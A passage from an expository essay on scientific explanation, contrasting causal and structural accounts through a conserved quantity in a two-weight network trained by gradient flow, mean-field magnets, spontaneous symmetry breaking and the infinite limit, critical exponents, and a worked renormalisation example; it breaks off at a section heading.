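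The reply by French and Saatsi is the most useful one for networks. In physics, Emmy Noether's theorem connects continuous symmetries with conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system changes. One can often derive either from the other. But if someone changed the shape of a planet's star from a sphere to something less symmetrical, different quantities would stay constant as the planet moved. No one can change which quantities stay constant without changing the forces or some other feature of the system. French and Saatsi extend this reasoning to symmetries of the whole universe. The extension is less secure, because the direction of explanation in the planet example comes from manipulating the system, and nobody could manipulate the symmetries of the whole universe.

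### Keeping out bad models

An account of explanation should also exclude models that merely fit the observations. This is hard for Bokulich, who wants to allow that some fictions explain. King, in *On Structural Accounts of Model-Explanations*, discusses Bokulich's example of an electron in a stadium-shaped enclosure. A billiard ball usually bounces around chaotically there, but from certain starting points it repeats a simple path, such as a rectangle or a bow tie. An electron has no definite path, but one is more likely to find it along those repeating paths. Physicists call the resulting patterns *scars*.

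Bokulich says that the billiard paths explain the scars, although no electron follows those paths. She requires an explanation of this kind to meet three conditions: it must use a model, features of the target must depend on the structures that the model represents, and there must be a justification for applying the model to the target. Here the justification is Martin Gutzwiller's theory, which connects classical paths with quantum states.

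Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson objected that Ptolemy's astronomy seems to qualify too. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre went around the Earth. His model lets us calculate how a planet's apparent backward motion would change if its epicycle were different. Bokulich replied that the model has no justification, because epicycles don't adequately represent the solar system. King answers that the justification alone then determines whether a model explains, and that it amounts to whatever scientists currently accept.

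King finds that comparing which what-if questions different models can answer works better than counting the answers, since even Ptolemy's model gives infinitely many, one for each moment of each day. Newton's theory covers what Ptolemy's model does and also predicts what would happen if the sun had a different mass. But by the same comparison, a full quantum calculation is better than the billiard paths, whereas Bokulich wanted the billiard paths to give the deeper explanation.

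One could instead count only questions about changes to the target itself. A physicist can change the shape of the enclosure, recalculate the billiard paths, and check whether the scars move with them. If a planet moved to a different orbit, an astronomer using Ptolemy's model would have to fit a new epicycle, because the model gives no way to calculate the new epicycle in advance. This criterion therefore excludes the epicycles as an explanation of the planet's motion. It doesn't exclude every use of Ptolemy's model, which correctly predicts what people see from different places on Earth. For a toy model of a network, the corresponding test is to change the real network or its training and see whether the toy model predicts the result without being refitted.

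### Topological explanations of networks

*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) applies a similar standard, which Daniel Kostić developed. A topological property explains an observed property only if the observed property would have been different had the topological property been different. The explanation must also answer the question someone is asking.

Rabiza's simplest case comes from Chris Olah. A network has to separate two classes of numbers. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. If each hidden layer has one neuron and the activation function φ is smooth and always rises, the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases, however many layers the network has. The outputs for class A therefore lie between those for the two halves of class B, and no single cut-off separates the classes. With two neurons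 in a layer, one can switch on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and an input belongs to class A if only the first is on.

This explains why training fails whatever the starting weights, but it explains less about why training succeeds. Rabiza says that a network with two or more neurons would classify the data accurately, but the second neuron only makes this possible, and training might still end at weights that misclassify some of the data. He also suggests that data in n dimensions need n + 1 hidden neurons. That is true when one class surrounds the other, as in this example, but a single neuron can separate two clusters that lie side by side. The number needed also depends on φ, since one neuron would be enough even for Olah's data if φ squared its input.

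Most topological work on networks doesn't include a proof of this kind. Spannaus and colleagues, whom Rabiza discusses, mapped the predictions of a network that sorts messages by newsgroup. Messages from an atheism group and a religion group formed overlapping clusters, and the network often misclassified them. But no one changed the clusters to see whether the errors would go away, so Rabiza counts the evidence as correlational. Other researchers have studied networks that take graphs as input, such as a map of who is friends with whom, and removed connections from the graph until the prediction changed. This shows that the prediction depends on those connections, but the evidence comes from interventions, so the result is better described as a causal explanation that cites a topological property.

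### A conservation law in a network with two weights

The network with a single linear hidden neuron shows both kinds of explanation at work on the same training run. With weights a and b it computes f(x) = abx, and this time it has to return 6 for the input 1, so the loss is L = ½(ab − 6)². Doubling a and halving b leaves the product ab unchanged, and so does any similar rescaling:

L(λa, b/λ) = L(a, b) for every λ other than zero.

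Since the loss doesn't change with λ, its derivative with respect to λ is zero. At λ = 1 this gives

a·∂L/∂a − b·∂L/∂b = 0.

*Gradient flow* is the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, so that the weights move continuously. Each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient: da/dt = −∂L/∂a and db/dt = −∂L/∂b. Substituting these into the previous equation gives

a·da/dt − b·db/dt = 0, and therefore d(a² − b²)/dt = 0.

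So a² − b² keeps its starting value throughout training. If training starts from a = 2 and b = 1, that value is 3. At the end of training, ab = 6 as well, so a⁴ − 3a² − 36 = 0. Training therefore ends at a ≈ 2.77 and b ≈ 2.16. Reversing both signs would also satisfy the equations, but a² can never fall below 3, so a can't pass through zero to become negative.

The final weights don't depend on how training reaches the target, as long as the loss depends only on the product and training ends at ab = 6. They would be the same if we replaced the squared error with its fourth power, or trained towards 10 for a while before going back to 6. The argument resembles Noether's theorem, but it needed its own derivation because gradient flow doesn't obey the equations of motion that her theorem assumes.

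A causal account describes how the weights change. The gradients are ∂L/∂a = (ab − 6)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 6)a. At the start, a grows at a rate of 4 and b at a rate of 8, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. The smaller weight therefore partly catches up, and both slow down as the product approaches 6. We can also work out the timing from this account, but not from the conservation law. With a step size of 0.01, the product passes 4 on the 11th step and 5.5 on the 23rd.

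The two accounts can also work together. Suppose someone pauses gradient flow when the product reaches 4, resets b to 1, and continues. At the pause a is about 2.40, so the reset raises a² − b² from 3 to about 4.77. One can then work out, without following the rest of the run, that it will end near a = 2.97 and b = 2.02.

Here too, one can reason in the wrong direction. If a² − b² stays constant from every starting point, then rescaling leaves the loss unchanged. But one can change the loss and see what happens to a² − b². Engineers often use *weight decay*, which penalises large weights, for example by adding ½c(a² + b²) to the loss. Rescaling changes this penalty, so adding it breaks the symmetry, and a² − b² shrinks in proportion to e^(−2ct).

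The final weights also depend on the learning rule. If a learned twice as fast as b, the constant quantity would be a²/2 − b², and the final weights would be about 3.09 and 1.94. So an explanation of the final weights has to include the starting weights, the learning rule and the symmetry of the loss.

### Larger networks and finite steps

The same argument applies to a linear network with whole layers of neurons. Let W₁ be the matrix of weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the matrix of weights out of it, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x. The loss depends only on the product W = W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves W unchanged.

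Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. Under gradient flow,

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ,

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The product rule then gives

d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt = −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ − W₁GᵀW₂ = d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt.

The difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is therefore constant. Each diagonal entry corresponds to one hidden neuron and equals the sum of that neuron's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

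Part of this still holds in a nonlinear network. If φ replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the output, so the diagonal entries stay constant. The off-diagonal entries generally change, because mixing different neurons is no longer a symmetry. If φ is a smooth S-shaped function, even rescaling a single neuron changes the output, and the argument gives no conserved quantity.

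Gradient flow is an idealised model, and actual training uses finite steps. For the network with two weights, one can calculate the difference exactly. Each step of size η turns a² − b² into

(1 − η²(ab − 6)²)(a² − b²).

Running gradient descent from a = 2 and b = 1 until the product settles at 6 gives these results:

| Step size | Final a² − b² | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow (the limit) | 3.000 | 2.772 | 2.164 |
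| 0.001 | 2.997 | 2.772 | 2.165 |
| 0.01 | 2.964 | 2.768 | 2.168 |
| 0.1 | 2.449 | 2.711 | 2.213 |

The quantity falls by about 0.1%, 1.2% and 18% in the three runs. For small steps, the explanation carries over with an error roughly proportional to the step size. At a step size of 0.1, the first step alone reduces the quantity from 3 to 2.52, though the final weights are within about 2.5% of the prediction.

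Above a step size of 1/6, the prediction of a final state fails altogether. Near a solution, each step multiplies the remaining error in the product by about 1 − η(a² + b²), and a² + b² is at least 12 when ab = 6. If η is greater than 1/6, the error grows, so the weights cannot settle at a solution. The symmetry of the loss is still exact, but the assumption that training follows gradient flow no longer holds.

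For someone interpreting a network, the two kinds of explanation compare as follows:

| | Causal explanation | Structural explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | A particular outcome, its timing, or what one part contributed | A pattern common to all systems with some feature, or why an outcome is impossible |
| What evidence supports it | Interventions on the network, including checks for other pathways | A derivation, together with checks that the network meets its assumptions closely enough |
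| Which what-if questions one can answer with it | What if this weight, activation or input had been different? | What if the symmetry, the constraint or the learning rule had been different? |
| How it fails | Another pathway produces the same behaviour, or the effect disappears on new inputs | An assumption is false in the real network, or several outcomes fit the constraint equally well |

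## Symmetry breaking in magnets and the problem of infinite size

Iron is magnetic at room temperature but not above about 770 °C. Physicists usually explain this with a model that has infinitely many atoms. By the strict definition, no finite magnet breaks a symmetry, however large it is. Adding atoms to a magnet is therefore not quite like making the steps smaller for the network with two weights, which made the prediction from gradient flow more accurate.

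### The mean-field magnet

In 1920 the physicist Wilhelm Lenz pictured a magnet as a lattice of arrows, as Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science* recounts. Each arrow, or *spin*, points up or down. Neighbouring spins have less energy when they point the same way, but heat flips them at random. Lenz's student Ernst Ising solved the model for a line of spins and found that random flips destroy the magnetism at every temperature. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved it for a flat sheet, in a proof that is notoriously hard to follow, and found that the sheet does become magnetic when it is cold enough.

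The *mean-field* magnet, also known as the Curie-Weiss model, is much easier to solve because every spin interacts equally with every other spin. Let there be N spins, each +1 (up) or −1 (down), and let m be their average, the *magnetisation*. The energy is

E = −N(½Jm² + hm),

where J is the strength of the interaction and h is the strength of an outside magnetic field.

Now consider one spin while the others stay as they are. Apart from a correction that vanishes as N grows, its energy is −(Jm + h) if it points up and +(Jm + h) if it points down. At temperature T, the probability of each direction is proportional to exp(−energy/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. With x = (Jm + h)/kT, the spin's average value is therefore

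(eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) = tanh x.

Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, do this calculation for a magnet with only one spin, whose average rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as the field increases. In the mean-field magnet, the other spins act on each spin much as a field would. Since all the spins are alike, each one's average must equal m. Without an outside field this gives

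m = tanh(m Tc/T), where Tc = J/k.

The equation always has the solution m = 0. At or above Tc, this is the only solution. Since tanh x < x for every positive x, a positive m would give tanh(m Tc/T) < m Tc/T ≤ m, so the two sides would differ. The same argument with the signs reversed excludes a negative m. Below Tc, the right-hand side starts out steeper than the left but never exceeds 1, so the two sides meet again at a positive m and, by symmetry, at the corresponding negative value. At T = 0.9Tc, the new solutions are m ≈ ±0.525, which means that about 76% of the spins point the same way.

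The *free energy* combines the energy with the number of ways to arrange the spins. For each spin it is

f(m) = −½Jm² + kT[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where p = (1 + m)/2 is the fraction of spins pointing up. The first term favours aligned spins. The second favours an even mixture, because there are far more ways to arrange one. The probability of a magnetisation m is roughly proportional to exp(−Nf(m)/kT), so the magnet is most likely to be where f is lowest.

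Above Tc, the graph of f against m has a single valley at m = 0. Below Tc, it has a hill in the middle and a valley on each side, a shape physicists call a *double well*. At 0.9Tc the lowest points are at m ≈ ±0.525. The solution m = 0 is now at the top of the hill, where the magnet is balanced like the upright pencil.

The assumption that every spin interacts with every other is false, and it affects the predictions. We can apply the same equation to a lattice by setting J to the number of neighbours each spin has times the strength of each interaction. For a line of spins, the equation predicts that magnetism appears below a temperature of 2, in units of the interaction strength divided by k. Ising showed that magnetism never appears in a line, so the explanation does not carry over to that case. For a square sheet, the equation correctly gives two ordered states but puts the critical temperature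 at 4, when the exact value is about 2.27.

### What symmetry explains and what it leaves to causes

Without an outside field, flipping every spin changes m to −m and leaves the energy the same. If there is a valley at +0.525, there must be an equally deep one at −0.525. This holds for any lattice whose energy has the same symmetry, but the symmetry doesn't explain why there are valleys away from zero. Above Tc the symmetry is the same, but there is only one valley. To explain the two ordered states, we also need the temperature and the interaction between the spins.

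The symmetry can't explain why a particular magnet ended up in one state and not the other. We need a cause for that, such as a stray magnetic field or a chance excess of up spins. If spins flip one at a time at random, and there are very many of them, the magnetisation follows

dm/dt = −m + tanh(m Tc/T),

with time in units of roughly one update per spin. Suppose a magnet with a million spins is at 0.9Tc and 505,000 of them point up, so that m = 0.01. The excess grows by about 11% per unit of time at first, and the magnet almost always ends near +0.525. If someone had turned over ten thousand of the up spins at the start, it would almost always have ended near −0.525. With a smaller excess, such as the 0.1% that is typical of a million random spins, later flips often decide the outcome.

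Symmetry breaking is *spontaneous* when both directions have the same energy. Fraser (2016), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Finite Systems*, contrasts this with *explicit* symmetry breaking, in which an outside field makes one direction lower in energy.

For a symmetry to be broken, a state that lacks it must also be stable. *Symmetry Breaking through Superselection by Boundary Conditions* (Borsboom and Dupont, 2026) gives the example of a row of spins that don't interact. Every arrangement has the same energy, so "all up" is a lowest-energy state without the symmetry, and it meets a common textbook definition of spontaneous symmetry breaking. But a slight disturbance can flip any one spin without affecting the rest. In a magnet, the spins depend on one another over long distances, so a disturbance has to flip a large share of them together.

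### Curie's principle

In 1894 Pierre Curie proposed that "the symmetries of the causes are to be found in the effects", as *Which Curie's Principle?* (Castellani and Ismael, 2015) words it. This seems reasonable, because if nothing in the causes favours up over down, there is no reason for the effect to favour up. *Curie's Truism* (2016) describes spontaneous symmetry breaking as an apparent counterexample. Iron above its critical temperature has no preferred direction, and cooling doesn't introduce one, yet the cold iron is magnetised in a particular direction.

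One can defend the principle by looking more closely at the causes. In the equation for dm/dt, a magnet that starts at exactly m = 0 stays there. A magnet that reaches +0.525 must have started with a small excess of up spins or been disturbed on the way, so the full cause was asymmetric. If the disturbances are truly random, the principle can apply to the probabilities instead, since up and down are equally likely. Both defences leave a practical problem, because the asymmetry in the cause can be too small to find. Causes that look symmetric therefore don't guarantee a symmetric effect.

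### The problem of infinite size

The explanation of the cold magnet relied on there being two ordered states. Taken strictly, this leads to a problem:

1. A magnet breaks a symmetry spontaneously only if it has several equilibrium states that the symmetry turns into one another.
2. A magnet with finitely many spins has only one equilibrium state at each temperature, so only an infinite magnet can meet this condition.
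3. Every real magnet has finitely many spins.
4. So the theorem that a magnet has several equilibrium states is not about real magnets.

Yet real magnets behave much as the theorem would lead one to expect.

The second premise depends on what "equilibrium state" means. In statistical mechanics, it is a probability distribution over all the arrangements of the spins. For a finite magnet, the rule that probability is proportional to exp(−E/kT) gives exactly one distribution. Without an external magnetic field, each arrangement is as likely as the same arrangement with every spin reversed, so the average magnetisation is zero at every temperature.

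An infinite magnet has infinite energy, so the rule can't assign probabilities to whole arrangements. Physicists instead require each finite region to obey the rule, given the spins outside that region. Fraser describes an argument by Rudolf Peierls that more than one distribution can meet this requirement. Suppose we fix all the spins at the edge of a flat sheet to point up. Below the critical temperature, a spin in the middle will tend to point up, however far away the edge is. If we fix the edge spins to point down instead, the middle spin will tend to point down. The two distributions remain different as the sheet grows without bound.

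Infinite models are often harmless. Fraser compares the magnet with a long charged wire, which physicists treat as infinitely long when they calculate the electric field near it. As a real wire gets longer, its nearby field approaches that of the infinite wire. But a finite magnet has one equilibrium state whether it contains ten spins or 10²³, so the number doesn't approach the infinite magnet's two. The philosopher John Earman proposed the rule that an effect isn't a genuine physical effect if it disappears when we remove the idealisation. If we apply this rule strictly, magnets don't break symmetries.

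### How long a magnet stays magnetised

Premise 2 is true, but a single distribution can describe a magnet that almost never reverses. To reverse, the magnet has to cross the hill at m = 0 between the two valleys. At 0.9Tc the hill is about 0.0082kT per spin higher than the valleys, or 0.0082NkT for N spins, so the average time before the magnet reverses grows roughly as exp(0.0082N). The hill is much higher in a colder magnet.

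| Number of spins | Growth factor at 0.9Tc | Growth factor at 0.5Tc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 3,500 | 10¹⁴² |
| 10,000 | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁴¹⁸ |

Mathematicians have proved related results for *Glauber dynamics*, which repeatedly picks a spin at random and resets it with probabilities set by the temperature. The *mixing time* is the number of steps needed to get close to the equilibrium distribution from any starting arrangement. *The mixing time evolution of Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2008) shows that it is of order N log N above Tc, of order N^(3/2) at Tc, and exponential in N below Tc. But *Glauber dynamics for the mean-field Ising model* (2007) proves that below Tc the mixing time is at most of order N log N if the magnetisation is prevented from becoming negative. The magnet therefore settles quickly within a valley, and the long delay comes from crossing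 from one valley to another. *Sharp mixing time asymptotics of Glauber dynamics for the Curie-Weiss-Potts model* (2026) shows that the delay is also exponential when each spin has more than two possible values.

A magnet with 10²³ spins would take far longer than the age of the universe to reverse its magnetisation spontaneously. The average magnetisation of zero describes an even longer period, or many magnets, and is a poor guide to the behaviour of a single magnet. David Wallace, whom Borsboom and Dupont quote, takes the real sign of symmetry breaking in a finite system to be that it almost never moves between its ordered states.

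How many spins count as "many" depends on how long someone watches the magnet. *Criteria for the absence of quantum fluctuations after spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2014) recommends comparing the time a quantum system takes to leave an ordered state with the timescale the observer cares about, and estimates that 100 to 10,000 particles are enough in practice. This estimate holds for the mean-field magnet at 0.5Tc, but at 0.9Tc a magnet with 100 spins would reverse too often to count as magnetised.

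### The order of limits

The result also depends on whether one removes the outside field before or after making the magnet infinite. A small field h makes one valley slightly deeper than the other. Below Tc, the average magnetisation of a large magnet in equilibrium is then approximately

⟨m⟩ ≈ m₀ tanh(N m₀ h/kT),

where m₀ is the magnetisation at the bottom of the upper valley, 0.525 at 0.9Tc. If the field goes to zero first, the average is zero for every N, and it stays zero as N grows. If N goes to infinity first while h stays positive, the tanh goes to 1, and the average is still 0.525 after the field has gone to zero:

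lim (N→∞) lim (h→0) ⟨m⟩ = 0, but lim (h→0⁺) lim (N→∞) ⟨m⟩ = m₀.

Real magnets have a fixed size and are never entirely free of outside fields, so their average magnetisation depends on how large N m₀ h/kT is. If h is a millionth of kT, the average magnetisation is about 0.003 for ten thousand spins, 0.25 for a million and 0.525 for ten million. *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) says that a disturbance with an energy of order 1/N is enough to select a state. The second order of limits is therefore the better guide to large magnets.

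However, the formula applies in equilibrium. If a large magnet is already in the lower valley, a tiny field won't move it out in any reasonable time. The field can select the state much more easily while the magnet is cooling through Tc, when the hill is still low.

### Butterfield and Norton on limits

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, replies that large finite systems already show a weaker version of the behaviour that appears in the limit, and that this version is the physically real one. He illustrates this with a function that equals −1 below −1/N and +1 above 1/N, and rises in a straight line between them. The function is continuous for every finite N and has a jump at zero only in the limit. But at any given point other than zero, it equals its limit once N is large enough.

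Similarly, the magnetisation given by the formula above changes smoothly as the field goes from negative to positive, with a slope at zero field proportional to N. Butterfield and Bouatta explain why a finite magnet can't have a true jump: its properties come from a finite sum of exponentials, which is smooth. Physicists were once unsure whether they needed infinite systems to describe phase transitions, and at a meeting in 1937 Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote.

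For symmetry breaking, asking how many equilibrium states there are is like asking about continuity. The most likely magnetisation is more informative, and for a finite magnet it can be found by counting arrangements. At 0.9Tc it is ±0.56 for 100 spins and ±0.528 for 1,000, compared with ±0.525 in the infinite limit. Butterfield concludes that using the infinite model is justified because it is mathematically convenient and accurate enough. He adds that many such models become unrealistic again at enormous sizes. For a large enough magnet, for example, gravity would matter.

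Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, asks whether the limit needs to describe an infinite system at all. He defines an *approximation* as an inexact description of the target, and an *idealisation* as a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. The equation v = gt approximately gives the early speed of a body falling through air. If we introduce an imaginary body that falls through a vacuum, we have an idealisation. (This is narrower than the sense of "idealised model" used so far.)

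An approximation can't always be turned into an idealisation. Norton stretches a sphere of radius 1 into a capsule by inserting an ever longer cylinder between its halves. The ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. He then stretches the sphere into an ever longer ellipsoid. The shape again approaches an infinite cylinder, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The infinite cylinder is therefore a poor idealisation of a long ellipsoid, even though 2.36 is a good approximation of the ellipsoid's ratio.

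As the magnet grows, the strength of its magnetisation, ignoring direction, approaches 0.525. Both states of the infinite magnet have this strength, so in this respect the magnet is like the capsule. But the growing magnet's long-run average magnetisation without a field approaches zero, which is not the magnetisation of either infinite state, so in this respect it is like the ellipsoid. The infinite magnet can therefore help to explain how strongly a large magnet is magnetised, but not its long-run average.

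Norton also warns that infinite systems can behave in ways that no finite system does. For instance, an infinite chain of masses connected by springs can start moving without any cause, which violates determinism and the conservation of energy. He argues that physicists' well-known results on phase transitions need only approximations.

### Landsman and the tiny asymmetry

The problem looks worse in quantum mechanics. The lowest-energy state of a finite quantum magnet is usually unique, so it must be symmetric. For a large magnet, it is an equal combination of "nearly all up" and "nearly all down", like Schrödinger's cat. No one finds magnets in such a state. A long wait between reversals doesn't solve this, because a magnet in the combined state isn't in either of the two states to begin with.

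Landsman (2013), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, points out that there is a second state with almost the same energy, and that in his examples the gap Δ between them shrinks exponentially as the magnet grows. Suppose a small asymmetry lowers the energy of the up state by ε and raises that of the down state by ε. If we ignore all the higher-energy states, the probability of finding the magnet up in its new lowest-energy state is

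½(1 + ε/√(ε² + Δ²/4)).

Suppose Δ = e⁻ᴺ and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, in the same units. With 10 spins the probability is 50.0002%, so the asymmetry has almost no effect. The probability rises to about 55% with 20 spins and more than 99.9999% with 30. This still happens if the asymmetry shrinks as the magnet grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than the gap. The same reasoning works for a quantum version of the mean-field magnet, according to *Quantum spin systems versus Schroedinger operators* (2018).

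Landsman suggests that the asymmetry could come from the surroundings or a defect in the material. He concludes that, strictly speaking, spontaneous symmetry breaking doesn't exist, because small systems stay symmetric, large ones have an explicit asymmetry, and infinite ones aren't real. Borsboom and Dupont similarly prefer to call it "subtle" symmetry breaking, and stress that the disturbance reaches the system through its boundary with the environment. So the explanation of a particular outcome is causal, and the tiny gap explains why such a small cause is enough.

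This calculation finds the lowest-energy state once the asymmetry is present, but it doesn't describe how a magnet reaches that state. Borsboom and Dupont say physicists are still investigating this process, which is closely related to the problem of why quantum measurements have definite outcomes.

### Is the limit indispensable?

Robert Batterman thinks that explanations of phase transitions need the infinite limit. Butterfield quotes him as writing in 2005 that "real systems exhibit physical discontinuities", and in 2010 that "no de-idealizing story is possible even in principle". Batterman agrees that a kettle contains finitely many molecules, and he later called some of his earlier wording sloppy, preferring to speak of a qualitative change at a given scale. Fraser considers how this view would apply to symmetry breaking. Having several equilibrium states would be a real feature of large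 magnets that only an infinite model can represent.

Batterman is right that we can't start with the theorem about several equilibrium states and add a small correction for finite size. But this makes the limit indispensable only if we want to explain why there are several equilibrium states in the strict sense. To explain why a magnet stays magnetised, we can use the double well and the long waiting time, both of which we can calculate for a finite magnet. Fraser also points out that many systems, especially those with long-range interactions, have no well-defined infinite limit, so if any of them break symmetries, the explanation can't depend on such a limit.

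## Why an unrealistic model can explain a real system

The mean-field model of a magnet falsely assumes that the magnet is infinitely large and that every spin interacts equally with every other. Even so, it correctly predicts that a cold sheet of spins has two ordered states. This could be because the model shares whatever feature of the sheet produces those states, or because the differences between the model and the sheet don't affect them. Philosophers have developed each of these ideas into an account of how models explain.

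### Common features and minimal models

According to a *common-features account*, a model explains a phenomenon because it accurately represents the features of the real system that the phenomenon depends on. Woodward's account and the mechanistic accounts are of this type. So is Strevens's, because he holds that only a model's true assumptions explain the phenomenon.

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that these accounts get some important cases wrong. They discuss *minimal models*, which leave out nearly everything about the systems that scientists use them to understand. They say such a model explains because we can show that the details in which the systems differ are irrelevant to the behaviour in question.

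Their main example is a model of a flowing fluid. Particles sit on a hexagonal grid, and at each time step every particle moves one step in one of six directions. If particles meet and their momenta cancel, their directions turn by 60 degrees. The particles are nothing like water molecules, but the average motion of thousands of them closely follows the Navier-Stokes equations, which engineers use for real fluids. In a simulated pipe, for example, the flow is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls along a parabola, as it does when water moves slowly through a real pipe.

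The grid and the water have three features in common. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), the number of particles and their total momentum stay constant (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction (symmetry). Batterman and Rice agree, but they think that an explanation which only lists these features leaves three questions open:

1. Why are these features necessary for the behaviour?
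2. Why don't the other details matter?
3. Why do such different fluids have these features in common?

The model's history shows why someone might ask the first question. In an earlier version, particles moved in four directions on a square grid. Its collisions were also local and conserved particles and momentum, but the large-scale flow depended on its direction relative to the grid and so did not obey the Navier-Stokes equations. Six directions give enough symmetry and four do not, which is hard to guess without doing the calculation.

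### Critical exponents

Batterman and Rice take their idea of a demonstration from the physics of phase transitions. As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature Tc, its magnetisation m falls to zero. Let ε = 1 − T/Tc measure how far below Tc the magnet is. Close to Tc,

m ∝ ε^β.

The number β is a *critical exponent*. Physicists call m an *order parameter*, a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and nonzero on the other.

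For the mean-field magnet we can calculate β from the equation m = tanh(m Tc/T). Near Tc the magnetisation is small, and tanh x is approximately x − x³/3 for small x. Substituting this and dividing by m gives

m² ≈ 3(T/Tc)²(1 − T/Tc), and therefore m ≈ √3 · ε^(1/2).

So β is 1/2.

A fluid also has an order parameter, the difference in density between its liquid and its vapour. The two can coexist below the fluid's critical temperature, which is 647 K for water and about 304 K for carbon dioxide, and the difference shrinks to zero as the temperature rises to that point. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) reproduces a graph that E. A. Guggenheim published in 1945. Guggenheim divided each fluid's density and temperature by their critical values, and the measurements for eight different fluids then lay on a single curve.

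The exponents are as follows:

| System | Two ordered states at low temperature? | Exponent β |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field magnet | Yes | 1/2 |
| Line of spins (Ising) | No | None, since there is no transition |
| Flat sheet of spins (Ising) | Yes | 1/8 |
| Three-dimensional lattice of spins (Ising) | Yes | About 0.326 |
| Carbon dioxide, xenon | Yes (liquid and vapour) | About 0.326 |

These differences are easy to measure. If we move a hundred times closer to the critical temperature, the order parameter falls to 10% of its earlier value in the mean-field magnet, about 22% in the three-dimensional lattice and 56% in the sheet.

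The exponents in the last two rows agree, although a lattice of arrows has almost nothing in common with a tank of xenon. This agreement is an example of universality. Leo Kadanoff, whom Batterman quotes, proposed that phase transitions fall into a small number of classes, which depend on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. Systems in the same *universality class* have the same exponents.

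Deciding which systems belong to the same class requires precise measurements. Batterman's exponents, from a 1971 paper by Kadanoff, are 0.315 for the three-dimensional lattice, 0.35 for the two fluids and 0.359 for superfluid helium. He treats these as equal within experimental error and puts all three in one class. Later work found an exponent of about 0.326 for both the lattice and the fluids, but put helium, whose order parameter takes two numbers to describe, in a separate class with an exponent close to 0.35. Iron belongs to another class, with an exponent of about 0.37, because its spins can point in any direction, not just up or down.

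The mean-field magnet therefore explains why a cold sheet has two ordered states, because in both systems the aligned spins hold each other in place. It doesn't explain how quickly the magnetisation disappears near Tc, since its exponent is wrong for both sheets and three-dimensional magnets. It fails completely for a line of spins, because it predicts a transition that doesn't occur.

### Renormalisation step by step

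Mean-field theory replaces a spin's neighbours with an average, which is a poor approximation near Tc. The magnet contains patches of mostly up spins, with patches of down spins inside them, and smaller up patches inside those. The *correlation length* is roughly the size of the largest patches. It grows as the magnet approaches Tc, and is infinite at Tc in an infinite magnet. Because there are patches of every size, we can't calculate the magnet's behaviour from a few spins at a time.

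*Renormalisation* deals with this by removing the smallest patches first. In the version that Kadanoff proposed, the steps are:

1. Divide the lattice into small blocks, say three spins by three, and replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of its nine spins do.
2. Shrink the picture by a factor of three, so that the new spins are as close together as the old ones were.
3. Find the interactions between the new spins that would give them the same large-scale behaviour.
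4. Repeat, and watch how the interactions change.

The third step is difficult, and Batterman says there is no general recipe for it. For a line of spins, however, we can do it exactly if we drop every second spin instead of taking a majority. Let K be the strength of the interaction between neighbours divided by kT. Suppose spin s₂ lies between s₁ and s₃, each being +1 or −1. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

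e^(Ks₁s₂) · e^(Ks₂s₃).

Since s₁s₂ is always +1 or −1, we can write e^(Ks₁s₂) as cosh K · (1 + s₁s₂ tanh K), and do the same for the other factor. Adding up the cases s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 then gives

2 cosh²K · (1 + s₁s₃ tanh²K).

This has the same form as the interaction between two neighbours. The two outer spins therefore behave as if they were neighbours with a new interaction K′, where

tanh K′ = tanh²K.

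The tanh of any finite K is less than 1, so squaring it makes it smaller. K shrinks towards zero as we repeat the step, however cold the line is, so spins far enough apart hardly influence each other. This is why a line never becomes magnetic above absolute zero.

In a sheet, each spin has neighbours in two directions, and dropping some of them creates new interactions among the rest. A simple approximation, due to Kadanoff and Alexander Migdal, first moves half of the connections on top of the other half. The remaining connections are then twice as strong, and the equation becomes tanh K′ = tanh²(2K). The interaction can now grow or shrink, depending on where it starts:

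| Starting point | K after 4 steps | K after 8 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Line, K = 2 | 0.63 | 0.00008 |
| Sheet, K = 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| Sheet, K = 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.97 |

The step leaves K unchanged at about 0.305, between 0.29 and 0.32. This value is a *fixed point*, and it marks the transition. A sheet with a larger K looks more and more ordered as we zoom out, and one with a smaller K looks more and more random. The corresponding critical temperature is 1/0.305, or about 3.28 in the units used earlier. Mean-field theory gives 4, and the exact value is 2.27.

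The fixed point also gives exponents. Near it, each step multiplies a small deviation from 0.305 by about 1.68 and halves the correlation length measured in the new spacing. So making the deviation 1.68 times smaller doubles the correlation length, which therefore grows as ε^(−ν), with ν = ln 2/ln 1.68 ≈ 1.34. The exact value is 1, so the approximation is crude, but the exponent depends only on what happens near the fixed point. Finding β also requires following how an external field grows from step to step.

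### How details disappear

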